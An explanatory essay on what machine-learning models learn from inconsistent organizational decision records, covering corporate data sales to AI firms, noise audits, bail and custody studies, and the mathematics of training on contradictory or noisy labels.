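# What Models Learn from the Records of Organizations That Decided Inconsistently

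## Organizational records as training data

Developers train many machine-learning models on decisions people made in the past. A model may learn to approve loans from a bank's old loan files, to rank applicants from a firm's hiring history, or to answer customers from old support tickets. A record here is a stored case together with what the organization decided, said or did about it. Training on records is simplest to reason about when the organization followed one rule, but often different officials applied different rules, the rules changed, or chance determined the outcome. Research on mislabeled data, expert judgment, preference learning and language models bears on what a model learns from such records, when it does better than the people it imitates, and when it turns their inconsistency into decisions that nobody can justify or that outsiders can game.

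### The market in company records

AI companies now pay for these records in bulk. In the best-known sale, Google won a bankruptcy auction in August for the data of Spirit Airlines, an American low-cost carrier that stopped flying in May 2026. Google bid $10 million and Mercor, an AI data and recruiting company, bid $7.5 million, as Axios reported in *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents*. The package held about 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages, along with audits, presentations, financial databases and project documents. SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026) cites a November court filing that gives much higher counts of about 1.9 billion emails and 664 million Teams items, though press reports of the judge's ruling later that month still gave the lower figures.

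Within weeks, the Association of Flight Attendants-CWA objected that the sale terms protected customers, although most of the confidential material concerned employees (Hong, *‘Adding insult to injury’*, 2026). The union did not ask the court to stop the sale. Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji, counsel for the privacy group EPIC, made the same point in *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers’ Data. That Can’t Fly* (2026). EPIC filed a brief supporting the union, and 121 members of Congress criticized the deal.

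Google then accepted stricter terms that exclude health data, drug and alcohol test results, safety and disciplinary records, and identity documents. An independent assessor must review the data after a contractor removes identifying details, and Google may not try to re-identify anyone. The union withdrew its objection on November 9, and Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on November 17, according to Smalley (2026) in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*. Airways Magazine's *Judge Approves Google's US$10 Million Purchase of Spirit Airlines Data* reports that the union filed a notice on the day of the ruling, making its withdrawal conditional on a final order that preserves the agreed protections.

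The argument in court was about privacy, but the agreement also affects what a model can learn, because it requires the de-identified records to stay linked to one another. The Next Web's *Google picked and paid for the firm anonymising the Spirit Airlines data* calls this the most important clause. The links let a developer connect a complaint with the chat about it and the refund that followed. They may also show which decisions came from the same employee, if each name is replaced with a fixed code and not simply removed.

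Smaller companies' data sells for much less. SimpleClosure, a firm that helps startups shut down, opened a sales platform called Asset Hub in April 2026. By October the platform had handled more than 150 deals, and the firm expected to return over $10 million to startups by the end of the year, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of the magazine's reporting. One founder, Keelan Miskell, netted roughly $25,000 for the code of a crypto startup and was waiting for perhaps $15,000 more for its workspace data in Google, Notion, Figma and Slack. TechSpot puts SimpleClosure's earlier deals at $10,000 to $100,000 per company.

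Companies that have not failed also receive offers for their internal data. Mercor offered up to $300,000 for the data of Warmly, a startup that had announced its own acquisition eight days earlier, but Warmly's founder declined. *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), an article in the Chinese business daily 科创板日报, describes this offer. It also reports that Protege, a company that helps firms judge whether their data are fit to sell, had handled at least $100 million of data deals by August, compared with about $30 million in the same period of 2025. SpaceX is reportedly considering buying data from failed startups too, according to Yildirim's *Elon Musk Reportedly Seeking Customer Data From Dead Startups to Train AI* (2026).

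Nobody outside these companies knows how much the data help. *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* points out that no company has released tests comparing training on real company records with the alternatives. The prices therefore reflect buyers' expectations more than any published result. Futurism's *Whale Fall* suggests that a company that went out of business may be a poor model of how to run one. That's a fair worry, but bankruptcy is weak evidence about the quality of any particular kind of decision. Debt and fuel prices can bankrupt an airline whose refund desk treats similar cases alike, and refunds at a profitable airline can depend on which employee opens the file.

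Researchers have trained models on a bankrupt company's correspondence before. In 2003 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission published the emails of Enron employees after investigating the energy trader, which had collapsed in 2001. The version most researchers use contains about half a million messages from about 150 people, many of them senior managers. It became a standard corpus for research on sorting email, and the research group EleutherAI later included it in the Pile, an open collection of text for training language models. Spirit's email archive is about 200 times as large, even by the lower count.

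### Three forms of record

An archive like Spirit's mixes several kinds of material. For training, the useful categories are cases with a decision attached, running text, and comparisons between two options.

A refund record is a good example of a case with a decision: the facts of the booking, then a yes or a no. (Spirit's original sale schedule listed refund records among the data on offer, Airways Magazine reports.) Developers use such records for supervised learning. The model takes in the facts of a case and outputs a probability for each possible decision. The training program then compares that output with the decision on file, which engineers call the label. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label:

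$$\text{penalty} = -\ln p(\text{recorded decision} \mid \text{facts of the case})$$

If the model gives approval a probability of 90 percent, the penalty is −ln 0.9, about 0.11, when the file shows an approval and −ln 0.1, about 2.30, when it shows a refusal. The program adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its outputs, to lower the penalty, and repeats this over thousands or millions of cases. It treats each label as the right answer, without checking whether it was right or whether another official in the same office would have decided the same way.

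Most of what Google bought seems to be running text, such as emails and chats. Language models train on text by next-word prediction. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The model takes in the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the same logarithmic penalty applies to the token that did come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

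$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

A model that gets better at predicting each token in an organization's archive also assigns higher probability to the archive's texts as a whole. Training treats a decision, such as a sentence refusing a refund, as tokens to predict, just like the greeting above it and the signature below. But an email thread can contain details that a table of decisions leaves out, such as who was writing, in which month, and after which memo from head office. The model can use these details to predict what comes next.

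The remaining form is the comparison, a note that somebody preferred one option to another. A manager picks one of two drafts, or a paid rater marks the better of two chatbot answers. Company archives probably hold few of these in clean form, and AI developers usually hire people to produce them. From the comparisons they fit a reward model, a model that gives each output a single score. The standard formula, which statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model, turns the scores $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ into the probability that a person will prefer $A$:

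$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The reward model gives each output a single score, regardless of who compared the outputs. Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen over the other. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73 percent, and a lead of two points raises it to 88 percent. Fitting the model means finding scores that make the recorded choices probable. The reward model is then used to train another model by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

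Much of the current demand comes from developers of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating software. Developers train agents in simulated workplaces, which Gizmodo and others call "reinforcement learning gyms", and can use all of this material together to do so. 科创板日报 gives an example of why buyers want linked records. An employee files a support ticket about being unable to log in, engineers discuss the cause in a chat, an email contains the fix, and the code repository shows the change. A developer can recreate the situation as it was when the ticket arrived, let an agent work on it, and reward the agent based on the result.

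When an agent handles a login fault, the result is easy to check by seeing whether the employee can log in afterwards. A refund request has no such test. The developer can score the agent by whether it agrees with what the company did at the time, but then any inconsistency in the company's decisions becomes part of the reward. Alternatively, the developer can write a rule and score against that, using the archive only to supply details for the tasks. Surge AI, which buys company data to build such environments, looks for conversations with variety and depth. Those qualities make the tasks richer, but they don't guarantee that the company treated like cases alike.

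### Rules, noise and bias

A rule, or policy, maps the facts of a case to a decision. An organization has a coherent rule if the same facts get the same decision no matter who decides or when. A coherent rule can still be harsh or stupid. Here, "judge" means anyone whose decisions or ratings end up as training data, whether an official, a manager, a hired annotator or a judge in court.

Noise is unwanted variation between decisions on the same or equivalent cases. Bias is an error that the decisions share in one direction. A refund desk that pays every passenger 10 percent too little has bias and no noise. If half of its staff pay 10 percent too much and the other half 10 percent too little, the desk has a lot of noise, and its errors cancel on average even though every passenger receives the wrong amount.

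A decision is arbitrary if it would change with something irrelevant to the case, such as which official was on duty. In a trained model, the irrelevant factor might be the random seed (the number that determines the random choices in training) or which past cases happened to be in the training set. A decision rule is exploitable if a person can steer it to their advantage by choosing inputs, cases or comparisons, without changing the merit of their case.

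Arbitrary decisions are not always exploitable. If an office settles claims by lottery, a claimant who gets only one draw cannot influence the outcome. If refused claimants can file again, however, they can improve their chances by persisting. A coherent rule can also be exploitable. If it depends on a box on the form that nobody verifies, claimants will soon learn to tick that box.

### The claims office

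An invented example, simple enough to work out by hand, shows how these things interact. An office handles claims that differ only in whether they are documented and whether they arrive on time. The four resulting types of claim are equally common.

Three officials decide claims. Ana approves every documented claim and refuses the rest, regardless of when they arrive. Ben approves every claim that arrives on time and refuses every late one, without looking at the documents. Cal approves half of all claims at random. Each claim goes to one of the three at random, with equal probability.

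| Type of claim | Ana | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented, on time | approves | approves | approves half |
| Documented, late | approves | refuses | approves half |
| Undocumented, on time | refuses | approves | approves half |
| Undocumented, late | refuses | refuses | approves half |

Ana and Ben each follow a rule consistently, and someone reading only Ana's files would work out hers within minutes. Cal follows no rule. The office as a whole has no rule either, because Ana approves documented claims that arrive late and Ben rejects them. All three officials approve exactly half of the claims they receive, so a manager who compared only their approval rates would not notice a problem.

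A developer then trains a model on several years of this office's files. Each file records the two facts about the claim and the decision, but not the official's name. The model can't have learned the office's rule, because the office never had one.

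## Why a record may contain no single rule, and how to tell

In the claims office, documented claims that arrive late succeed half the time. Anyone who knows Ana, Ben and Cal can explain why, but the developer has only the files, and very different offices could have produced the same pattern. Two officials may each follow their own rule. A single official may have followed Ana's rule until a memo in June and Ben's rule afterwards. The officials may all consider whether the claimant had a good excuse for being late, which the files don't record. One official may decide such claims differently from day to day. Or a panel may vote on every claim and reach inconsistent results even though each member's opinions are consistent.

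A developer needs to know which of these caused the inconsistency. If officials differed or a rule changed, the records contain several coherent rules, and someone who knows who made each decision and when can separate them. If the decisions varied by chance, there is no rule behind the variation to recover. If the reasons are missing, the organization may have followed one good rule throughout, but nobody can recover it from these files.

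### Different judges and changing rules

The US Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which enforces safety rules for trucking companies, at first let its investigators set fines using their own judgment. After a few years, the agency noticed that fines for identical violations varied by region and investigator. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), one of whom helped run the agency's meetings on the problem, describe the case in *“Noise” and Social Judgment Theory*. Each investigator may have been entirely consistent, but the agency's files as a whole still contained no single rule for setting the fine for a given violation.

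A rule can also change on a known date. Until 2019, magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, set bail for minor offenses from a written schedule. It started at $500 and rose in steps of $500 with the charges and the defendant's criminal history. A legal settlement then gave the magistrates discretion to decide each case individually. The county's public data go back to 2009, so a model trained on all of them would mix bail set by the schedule with bail set case by case. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, avoided this by studying only cases from 2020 onward.

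Many changes have no such date. Richard Cyert and James March argued in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) that a firm is a coalition of people who want different things, and that it mostly leaves these conflicts unsettled. One way it does this is by attending to goals one at a time. A firm under pressure both to keep production steady and to satisfy customers who want special orders may do one for a while and then the other. Because the two demands seldom come up together, nobody has to reconcile them. Firms also let each department decide by its own goals, and they settle for decisions that are good enough on every goal.

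A refund desk might refuse a request in April, when head office wants to cut costs, and grant the same kind of request in October, when head office wants to win back customers. No memo records the change. Each decision made sense given that month's goal, but the goal is not among the facts of the case.

### Decisions that do not answer the problem on file

A decade later, Cohen, March and Olsen (1972) went further in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, which describes what they call organized anarchies. These organizations have inconsistent and ill-defined preferences, their members do not understand the organization's processes, and people drift in and out of decisions. Universities were their main example. A decision to be made, such as filling a vacancy, is like a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and favorite solutions they have at the time.

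Cohen and colleagues turned this picture into a computer simulation with ten decisions, twenty problems and ten decision makers. Each problem attaches to one decision at a time and adds to the effort that decision requires. Each decision maker works on whichever available decision is closest to completion. The organization makes a decision once the decision makers have spent the required effort on it.

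An organization can reach a decision in three ways. In a decision by resolution, the participants work on the problems attached to the decision until they solve them. In a decision by oversight, they decide quickly, while the problems are attached to something else. In a decision by flight, the problems move to a more attractive decision, and the original one becomes easy to make because nothing is at stake in it any more.

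Across 324 simulated situations, only 40 percent of decisions resolved any problem. The organizations made nine of their ten decisions on average but left 12.3 of the twenty problems unsolved. Important decisions were less likely to resolve problems than minor ones. In organizations with a hierarchy, 86 percent of the important decisions that came up early were made by oversight or flight.

In an organized anarchy, a decision recorded after a problem is often not a response to it, though a reader or a model may assume it is. The simulation shows only what follows from its assumptions, not how common such decisions are in a real archive. Cohen and colleagues expected the theory to fit part of almost any organization's activity, but not all of it. A refund desk with a steady queue and fixed staff has few traits of an organized anarchy, while reorganizations, senior appointments and long email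 threads about strategy probably have more.

### A consistent court that contradicts itself

Voting can produce contradictions even when every voter reasons perfectly. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) takes an example from legal scholarship. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

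| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge's row is consistent with the law. Judge 1 finds no breach and Judge 2 finds no contract, so both correctly conclude that the defendant is not liable. The bottom row is inconsistent with the law that all three judges applied, because the court finds a contract and a breach but still finds the defendant not liable.

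The court can avoid the contradiction by voting only on contract and breach and deriving liability from those votes, in which case the defendant loses, or by voting only on liability, in which case the defendant wins. List and Pettit use the term "discursive dilemma" for the choice between keeping to the votes and keeping the results consistent. A court that switches between the two procedures will decide identical cases differently, even though no judge has changed an opinion.

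Even a unanimous vote can conflict with the majority's views on the reasons behind it. In another of their examples, three employees consider giving up a pay raise to buy a safety device. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each doubts a different one of these points, so all three vote against the sacrifice, even though a majority accepts each reason for it.

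List and Pettit prove that no procedure can guarantee consistent results if it accepts any consistent opinions from the members, treats the members alike, and settles every question by the same method, using only their votes on that question. Votes on rankings can produce a similar inconsistency, called a preference cycle. The problem can also arise when votes are months apart. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes, in June to raise defense spending, and in September on whether to cut spending elsewhere. Board minutes accumulate in the same way, so contradictions in them may come from how the votes were combined rather than from anyone's confusion.

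### Level, pattern and occasion noise

To measure inconsistency, a researcher can give the same set of cases to many judges. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein popularized this exercise in *Noise* (2021) under the name of noise audit, and they divide the variation it uncovers into parts. Level noise is the variation in the judges' averages: some are harsher than others across the board. Pattern noise is what remains once each judge's average severity and each case's average result are taken out. A judge who is mild on the whole but hard on repeat offenders contributes to it. Part of pattern noise is stable, and the rest, occasion noise, comes from the same judge treating the same case differently at different times. Measured as standard deviations, the parts add up in squares:

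$$\text{system noise}^2 = \text{level noise}^2 + \text{pattern noise}^2$$

$$\text{pattern noise}^2 = \text{stable pattern noise}^2 + \text{occasion noise}^2$$

In one study the book analyzes, 208 US federal judges proposed sentences for 16 invented cases. The average sentence was 7 years, and the system noise was 3.4 years. Level noise and pattern noise were about 2.4 years each, and their squares add up to the square of the system noise (2.4² + 2.4² ≈ 3.4²).

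The noise in the claims office divides up differently. Ana, Ben and Cal each approve half of their claims, so the office has no level noise. If an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the variance of decisions on a single type of claim averages 7/36. Stable patterns, mostly the difference between Ana's rule and Ben's, account for 4/36, and Cal's coin-flipping accounts for the other 3/36.

Doherty and colleagues object to calling the stable part noise at all. In their research tradition, a judge's stable pattern is a policy that reflects training, experience and values, and policies often differ because judges honestly disagree. The word "noise" fits well enough for a passenger whose refund depends on who opens the file. But the objection is a strong one for someone training a model, because a model can learn a stable pattern but not occasion noise.

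Researchers in their tradition also separate the two by fitting a formula to one judge's past decisions, using the facts of each case, and calculating the correlation $R$ between the formula's output and the judge's actual decisions. Doherty and colleagues treat $1 - R^2$, the share of variation that the formula misses, as an estimate of occasion noise. That is reasonable for an experiment where the judge saw only the listed facts, but not for office records, where the missed share also includes variation from unrecorded reasons and from any mismatch between the formula and the judge's real rule.

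The same approach shows why weak agreement between two judges doesn't prove that their rules differ. The expected correlation between their decisions is approximately

$$r \approx G \times R_1 \times R_2$$

where $G$ measures how similar the two fitted formulas are. Doherty and colleagues report a study of 16 insurance managers who assessed the same job applicants, with values of $R$ between 0.45 and 0.70. Two managers with identical formulas ($G = 1$) and an $R$ of 0.70 each would agree at only 0.49. For two managers at 0.45 the figure would be about 0.20.

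Asking officials what rule they follow is a poor substitute for fitting one to their decisions. When negotiators from the Dow Chemical Company and its union re-enacted a bitter strike in the early 1970s, the importance they said they gave each issue was a poor match for their actual ratings. People seem to be better at recognizing their rules than at stating them. In another study that Doherty and colleagues describe, seven of eleven accounting students could pick out, from a set of forty formulas, the one fitted to their own job choices.

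### The same case twice

The cleanest test is to give the same case to two groups of judges who don't know each other's decision. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has done this twice with submitted papers. In 2014 its program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the papers to two independent committees, which reached opposite decisions on 43 of 166 papers, or 26 percent. In 2021 the organizers repeated the experiment with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23 percent, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues reported in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023).

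These rates are low partly because the conference rejects most papers. Two committees that each accepted a bit under a quarter of the papers at random would disagree on about 35 percent. The actual committees did better than that, but most of the papers they agreed on were rejected by both. About half of the papers that one committee accepted in 2021 were rejected by the other, and the share was somewhat higher in 2014.

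Both committees read the same paper in the same year under the same instructions, so neither a missing field nor a change of rules can explain the disagreement. Different standards among reviewers can explain it, and so can chance variation within each reviewer. The experiments can't distinguish these two explanations because no reviewer unknowingly judged the same paper twice.

Organizations seldom decide the same case twice on purpose, so a developer who has only ordinary records must look for indirect signs of inconsistency. Each sign depends on a field that the records may lack.

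| Source of incoherence | What the archive must contain | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Judges with different rules | A name or fixed code for whoever decided | Decisions become much easier to predict once the model knows the judge |
| A changed rule | Dates | Decisions on similar cases shift after a certain time |
| Unrecorded reasons | Notes, emails or officials who can still answer questions | Exceptions turn out to have explanations |
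| Chance within one judge | Cases that the same judge decided twice | The same judge, with the same information, decides differently |
| Combined votes | Each member's vote on each question | Every member is consistent and the totals are not |

### The Harris County magistrates

The Harris County data show which magistrate decided each case, so Manchanda and colleagues used them to study whether each magistrate follows a rule. After hearing a prosecutor and a public defender, a magistrate either grants a personal bond, which releases the defendant on a promise to return to court, or requires a secured bond, which the defendant must pay for before being released. From 531,921 cases, the researchers excluded automatic releases, cases that magistrates had settled on paper, incomplete files, and some others, which left 22,361 cases and 21 magistrates. The magistrates refused a personal bond in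 82.5 percent of these cases.

The researchers described each magistrate with decision trees. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant is over 24 or has more than one earlier warrant, that ends in a predicted decision. They allowed at most five questions in a row. Many trees can fit the same decisions almost equally well, so they collected every tree whose score was within 1 percent of the best possible. The sets ranged from 7 trees for one magistrate to 1,188 for another.

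A case counted as unexplained if every tree in the magistrate's set predicted the wrong decision. This is stricter than checking one tree, which might get a case wrong only because it uses age where an equally good tree uses warrants. The share of unexplained cases ranged from 2 to 33 percent across magistrates and was about 18 percent overall.

Manchanda and colleagues read the forms for 100 of these cases, which look like the best candidates for whim or prejudice, and traced all of them to errors or gaps in the data. On some forms the magistrate had ticked the boxes for both kinds of bond, which cannot both apply. Some defendants faced charges or were in custody in other counties, which the Harris County data did not cover. In other cases the magistrate mentioned something from the hearing that the data had no field for. For example, two defendants faced the same class of family assault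 charge, but only one received a personal bond, because the other attack had been more violent.

The study's most useful result for anyone training on records is that decisions may have had ordinary reasons even when they look arbitrary in a table. A developer who deletes such decisions as errors or dismisses them as noise may be discarding the cases the judge examined most closely.

It doesn't show that chance played no part. Almost any hearing contains some detail that is missing from a table, and the researchers do not report reading a matching sample of explained cases to see whether those contained as many such details. The law also requires magistrates to give reasons when they demand a secured bond, so even a decision made on a whim would come with a reason. And since there are only two possible decisions, a random one will often match a tree's prediction by luck and be counted among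 the explained cases.

After the researchers removed the unexplained cases, which no good tree could fit, a single small tree reproduced between 75 and 100 percent of each magistrate's remaining decisions, and at least 85 percent for 17 of the 21. Some of that success is due to the removal, so the differences between magistrates are more informative. The trees for one magistrate, Judge 16, were wrong on about 6 percent of that magistrate's own cases and on far more of the cases of Judges 1 and 8. Age mattered for all 21 magistrates and the number of earlier warrants for 19, but the other important variables differed. Race was among the 15 most important for 12 magistrates. For defendants aged 24 or younger, the trees for Judges 4 and 9 predicted opposite decisions 94 percent of the time.

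The researchers also compared actual decisions on similar cases. They took a case, found one similar case decided by the same magistrate and another decided by a different magistrate, and repeated this about a thousand times for each pair of magistrates. Similar cases had the same outcome 76 percent of the time when the same magistrate decided both and about 55 percent of the time when different magistrates did.

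When magistrates refuse 82.5 percent of requests, two cases picked at random from the whole dataset will have the same outcome about 71 percent of the time (0.825² + 0.175²). The 55 percent agreement between magistrates, which Manchanda and colleagues call "close to random guessing", is below that baseline, and the 76 percent agreement within one magistrate's decisions is only slightly above it. The baseline is rough because the researchers averaged over pairs of magistrates, which gives a lenient magistrate with few cases more weight than in the dataset as a whole. The gap between the two agreement figures is more reliable than either figure alone, since both start from the same cases.

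Part of the gap might reflect differences in the cases rather than the magistrates. A program that predicted the magistrate from the facts of a case was right 12.7 percent of the time, against 4.8 percent for blind guessing, so the magistrates did not receive quite the same mix of cases. The evidence for different personal rules and for missing information is still strong. We don't know how much one magistrate's decisions vary by chance, because no magistrate decided the same case twice.

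### French custody rulings

If judges follow different rules, a model trained on one judge's decisions should predict that judge better than a model trained on other judges' decisions. Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, tested this on 18,937 rulings by French courts of appeal about where a child should live after its parents separate. French law lists considerations for these cases but doesn't weight them, so judges have wide discretion. Reusing judges' names to analyze or predict their decisions is a crime in France, punishable by up to five years in prison, so Zambrano replaced the names with dictionary words before linking any judge to an outcome. Developers elsewhere may also lack permission to use judges' names, even if they have them.

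A language model extracted the facts and the outcome of each ruling. Zambrano trained a separate model for each of the 13 presiding judges with more than 300 rulings, and one pooled model on the 11,975 rulings of all the other judges. The pooled model had 15 to 39 times as much data as each single-judge model. Zambrano scored the models with macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to the three possible outcomes: the child lives with the mother, the father, or both in turn.

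On rulings held back from training, the single-judge models beat the pooled model for all 13 judges with random forests, and for 9 of 13 with each of the two other learning algorithms. With random forests, the margin ranged from 0.2 points to almost 15. The highest score, 92.9, came from a test on only 63 rulings. In a second run with a different balance of outcomes in the training data, the same judge's model scored 86.5, below the pooled model's 88.6.

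The comparison favors the single-judge models. The pooled model had seen none of the 13 judges' rulings, so the result is weak evidence about how a model trained on all the judges together would perform. Most of the 13 sat at a single court, and their models may have learned the habits of the court or the region as well as those of the judge. A case with two children also produces two rulings with nearly the same facts and probably the same outcome. If one sibling's ruling was in the training data and the other's was in the test data, the single-judge model had an advantage over the pooled model.

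With random forests, the pooled model scored between 69 and 84 on judges absent from its training data, which would be impossible if each judge followed a private rule with nothing in common. Most of what the judges' rules share seems to be their reliance on what the family asked for. When Zambrano removed the parents' requests and the children's stated wishes from the data, the pooled model's score on its own test rulings fell from 79 to 61. Judges differed more over practical matters such as housing, work and distance from school, which carried 9 percent of the weight in one judge's model and 31 percent in another's.

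## What training extracts from contradictory labels

The pooled custody model could predict the decisions of unfamiliar judges because the judges' rules overlapped. Where rules conflict, the files contain opposite decisions on the same facts, and no model can match every decision. A short calculation shows what a model learns instead.

### The share of each decision

Take all the files with identical facts, and let $q$ be the share of them that show an approval. The model receives the same input each time, so it has to give every one of these files the same probability of approval, $p$. Its average penalty is

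$$L(p) = -q \ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

and the slope of that penalty is

$$L'(p) = -\frac{q}{p} + \frac{1-q}{1-p} = \frac{p-q}{p(1-p)}$$

The slope is negative when $p$ is below $q$ and positive when $p$ is above it, so the penalty is lowest at $p = q$. If 70 of 100 identical cases ended in approval, training pushes the model toward a 70 percent probability of approval.

Engineers call this penalty cross-entropy. *Dynamics to decision* (2026) splits it into two parts:

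$$L(p) = H(q) + D(q \,\|\, p)$$

The first part, the entropy $H(q)$, depends only on how divided the files are, so training cannot remove it. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $p$ is from $q$ and is zero only when the two are equal. For $q = 0.7$ the entropy is 0.61. An overconfident model that gave approval a probability of 99 percent would have an average penalty of 1.39, more than twice as much. With more than two possible decisions, the best probability for each is still its share in the files.

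Many records contain amounts, such as fines or refunds, and developers often train models on these with squared error, the square of the gap between the predicted and recorded amounts. *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (Berzal, 2025) shows that the best prediction under squared error is the average of the recorded amounts. Suppose that 60 percent of an agency's investigators fine a certain violation $1,000 and the other 40 percent fine it $4,000. The model will predict $2,200, a fine that no investigator set. If the developer uses the size of the gap instead of its square, the best prediction is the median, which here is $1,000. The choice of error measure thus determines whether the model predicts the average fine or the one set by the larger group.

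### The claims office, solved

Ana approves documented claims, Ben approves claims that arrive on time, and Cal approves a random half of all claims. Each handles a third of the claims, so the approval rate for a type of claim is the average of the three officials' rates for that type. For documented claims that arrive on time, it is (1 + 1 + ½)/3, or 5/6.

| Type of claim | Share approved in the files | Uncertainty per decision |
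|---|---|---|
| Documented, on time | 5/6 | 0.65 bits |
| Documented, late | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Undocumented, on time | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Undocumented, late | 1/6 | 0.65 bits |

The last column is the entropy in base 2. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) interprets such figures as the average number of bits needed to write down each decision, using a code based on the model's probabilities. The average across the four types is about 0.83 bits. Someone who knew only that the office approves half of all claims would need 1 bit per decision, so knowing both facts about a claim saves only 0.17 bits.

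If the file also names the official, Ana's and Ben's decisions become certain and only Cal's still carry 1 bit of uncertainty each, so the average falls to 0.33 bits. The name is useless without the facts, because all three officials approve half of their claims, but combined with the facts it removes another half a bit of uncertainty. A file that reveals the official another way, such as through the wording of a note, could give a model the same advantage.

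None of the three officials follows the pooled rule, but it looks like a sensible points system. The odds of approval are 1 to 5 for a claim that is neither documented nor on time, 1 to 1 for a claim that is only one of these, and 5 to 1 for a claim that is both, so each merit multiplies the odds by five. An auditor who inspected the model could conclude that the office weighs documents and punctuality equally, although no official considers both.

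This averaging is general. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) considers a model trained on the decisions of several experts, with each case decided by an expert chosen at random. With unlimited data and no restriction on what the model can represent, the probability it gives each decision is the average of the experts' probabilities.

### From probabilities to decisions

The developer still has to turn these probabilities into approvals and refusals. One way is sampling, in which the program approves each claim with the probability the model assigns it. Each mixed claim (documented or punctual, but not both) then gets its own coin toss. Sampling faithfully reproduces the old office's behavior, including the possibility of different answers to identical claims.

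Under most-likely-answer decoding, the program always gives the answer with the higher probability. It approves every claim that is documented and on time, which removes Cal's random refusals. Many of the gains from averaging judges come from removing errors of this kind. But for mixed claims, a tiny chance imbalance in the files decides the outcome for the whole type. If 508 of 1,000 past claims that were documented but late were approved, the program will approve all such claims in future, and if only 492 were approved, it will refuse them all.

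It does this separately for the two mixed types, so four rules are possible, each with a probability of about a quarter:

| Documented, late | Undocumented, on time | Resulting rule | Share of claims approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| approve | refuse | Ana's | 50% |
| refuse | approve | Ben's | 50% |
| approve | approve | Either merit is enough | 75% |
| refuse | refuse | Both merits are necessary | 25% |

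Each of these rules is coherent, but the office's practice gives no reason to prefer one over another, and half the time the model learns a rule that no official followed. Small differences in the files might also triple the number of claims the model approves, even though every official approved exactly half.

### Errors around a correct rule

Research on label noise assumes that each case has a correct decision and that the file sometimes shows the wrong one. This assumption is too strong for the claims office, but it fits some records well, such as the Harris County forms on which a magistrate had ticked both boxes.

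Let $\eta$ be the probability, given the facts, that approval is correct. Let $\rho_+$ be the chance that a case deserving approval has a refusal on file, and $\rho_-$ the chance that a case deserving refusal has an approval on file. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, give the share of approvals that the files will show:

$$\tilde\eta = (1-\rho_+)\,\eta + \rho_-(1-\eta)$$

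A well-trained model learns $\tilde\eta$, while the developer wants $\eta$. If both kinds of error are equally common, with rate $\tau$, the formula simplifies to

$$\tilde\eta - \tfrac12 = (1-2\tau)\left(\eta - \tfrac12\right)$$

*Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) points out that the factor $1-2\tau$ is positive for any error rate $\tau$ below one half. The noise therefore moves the probability toward 50 percent but never past it, so the most likely answer stays the same.

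If a second official who follows Ana's rule replaces Ben in the claims office, Cal still decides a third of the claims and contradicts that rule on half of those, so 1/6 of all decisions are errors. The files then contain approvals for 5/6 of documented claims and 1/6 of undocumented ones, whether or not they arrived on time. Choosing the model's most likely answer for each claim therefore recovers Ana's rule exactly. Random errors around one rule are much less of a problem than two consistent officials who follow different rules.

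The guarantee holds only if the developer uses a 50 percent cutoff for approval. Menon and colleagues show that if a fraction $\tau$ of the labels in each class is wrong, a cutoff of $t$ for the true probability corresponds to a cutoff of $t + \tau(1-2t)$ for the probability learned from the noisy files. Suppose a lender wants to approve only applicants with at least a 90 percent chance of deserving it, and 20 percent of the labels in each class are wrong. The lender should then set the model's cutoff at 74 percent. A 90 percent cutoff would approve nobody, because the model's probability never exceeds 80 percent, even for an applicant who certainly deserves approval.

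Errors are often more common in one direction. In 2013 Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, worked out what happens if the error rate depends on which decision is correct. A model that gives the most likely answer on file will approve a case only if

$$\eta > \frac{\tfrac12 - \rho_-}{1-\rho_+-\rho_-}$$

An office might wrongly refuse 30 percent of the claims it should approve but never approve one it should refuse. A model trained to predict the office's more likely decision would then approve a claim only if its chance of deserving approval were above 0.5/0.7, or about 71 percent, instead of 50 percent. The model would refuse a claim with a 65 percent chance of deserving approval, because the chance that the office approved it is only 45.5 percent. Training on more files would not remove this bias.

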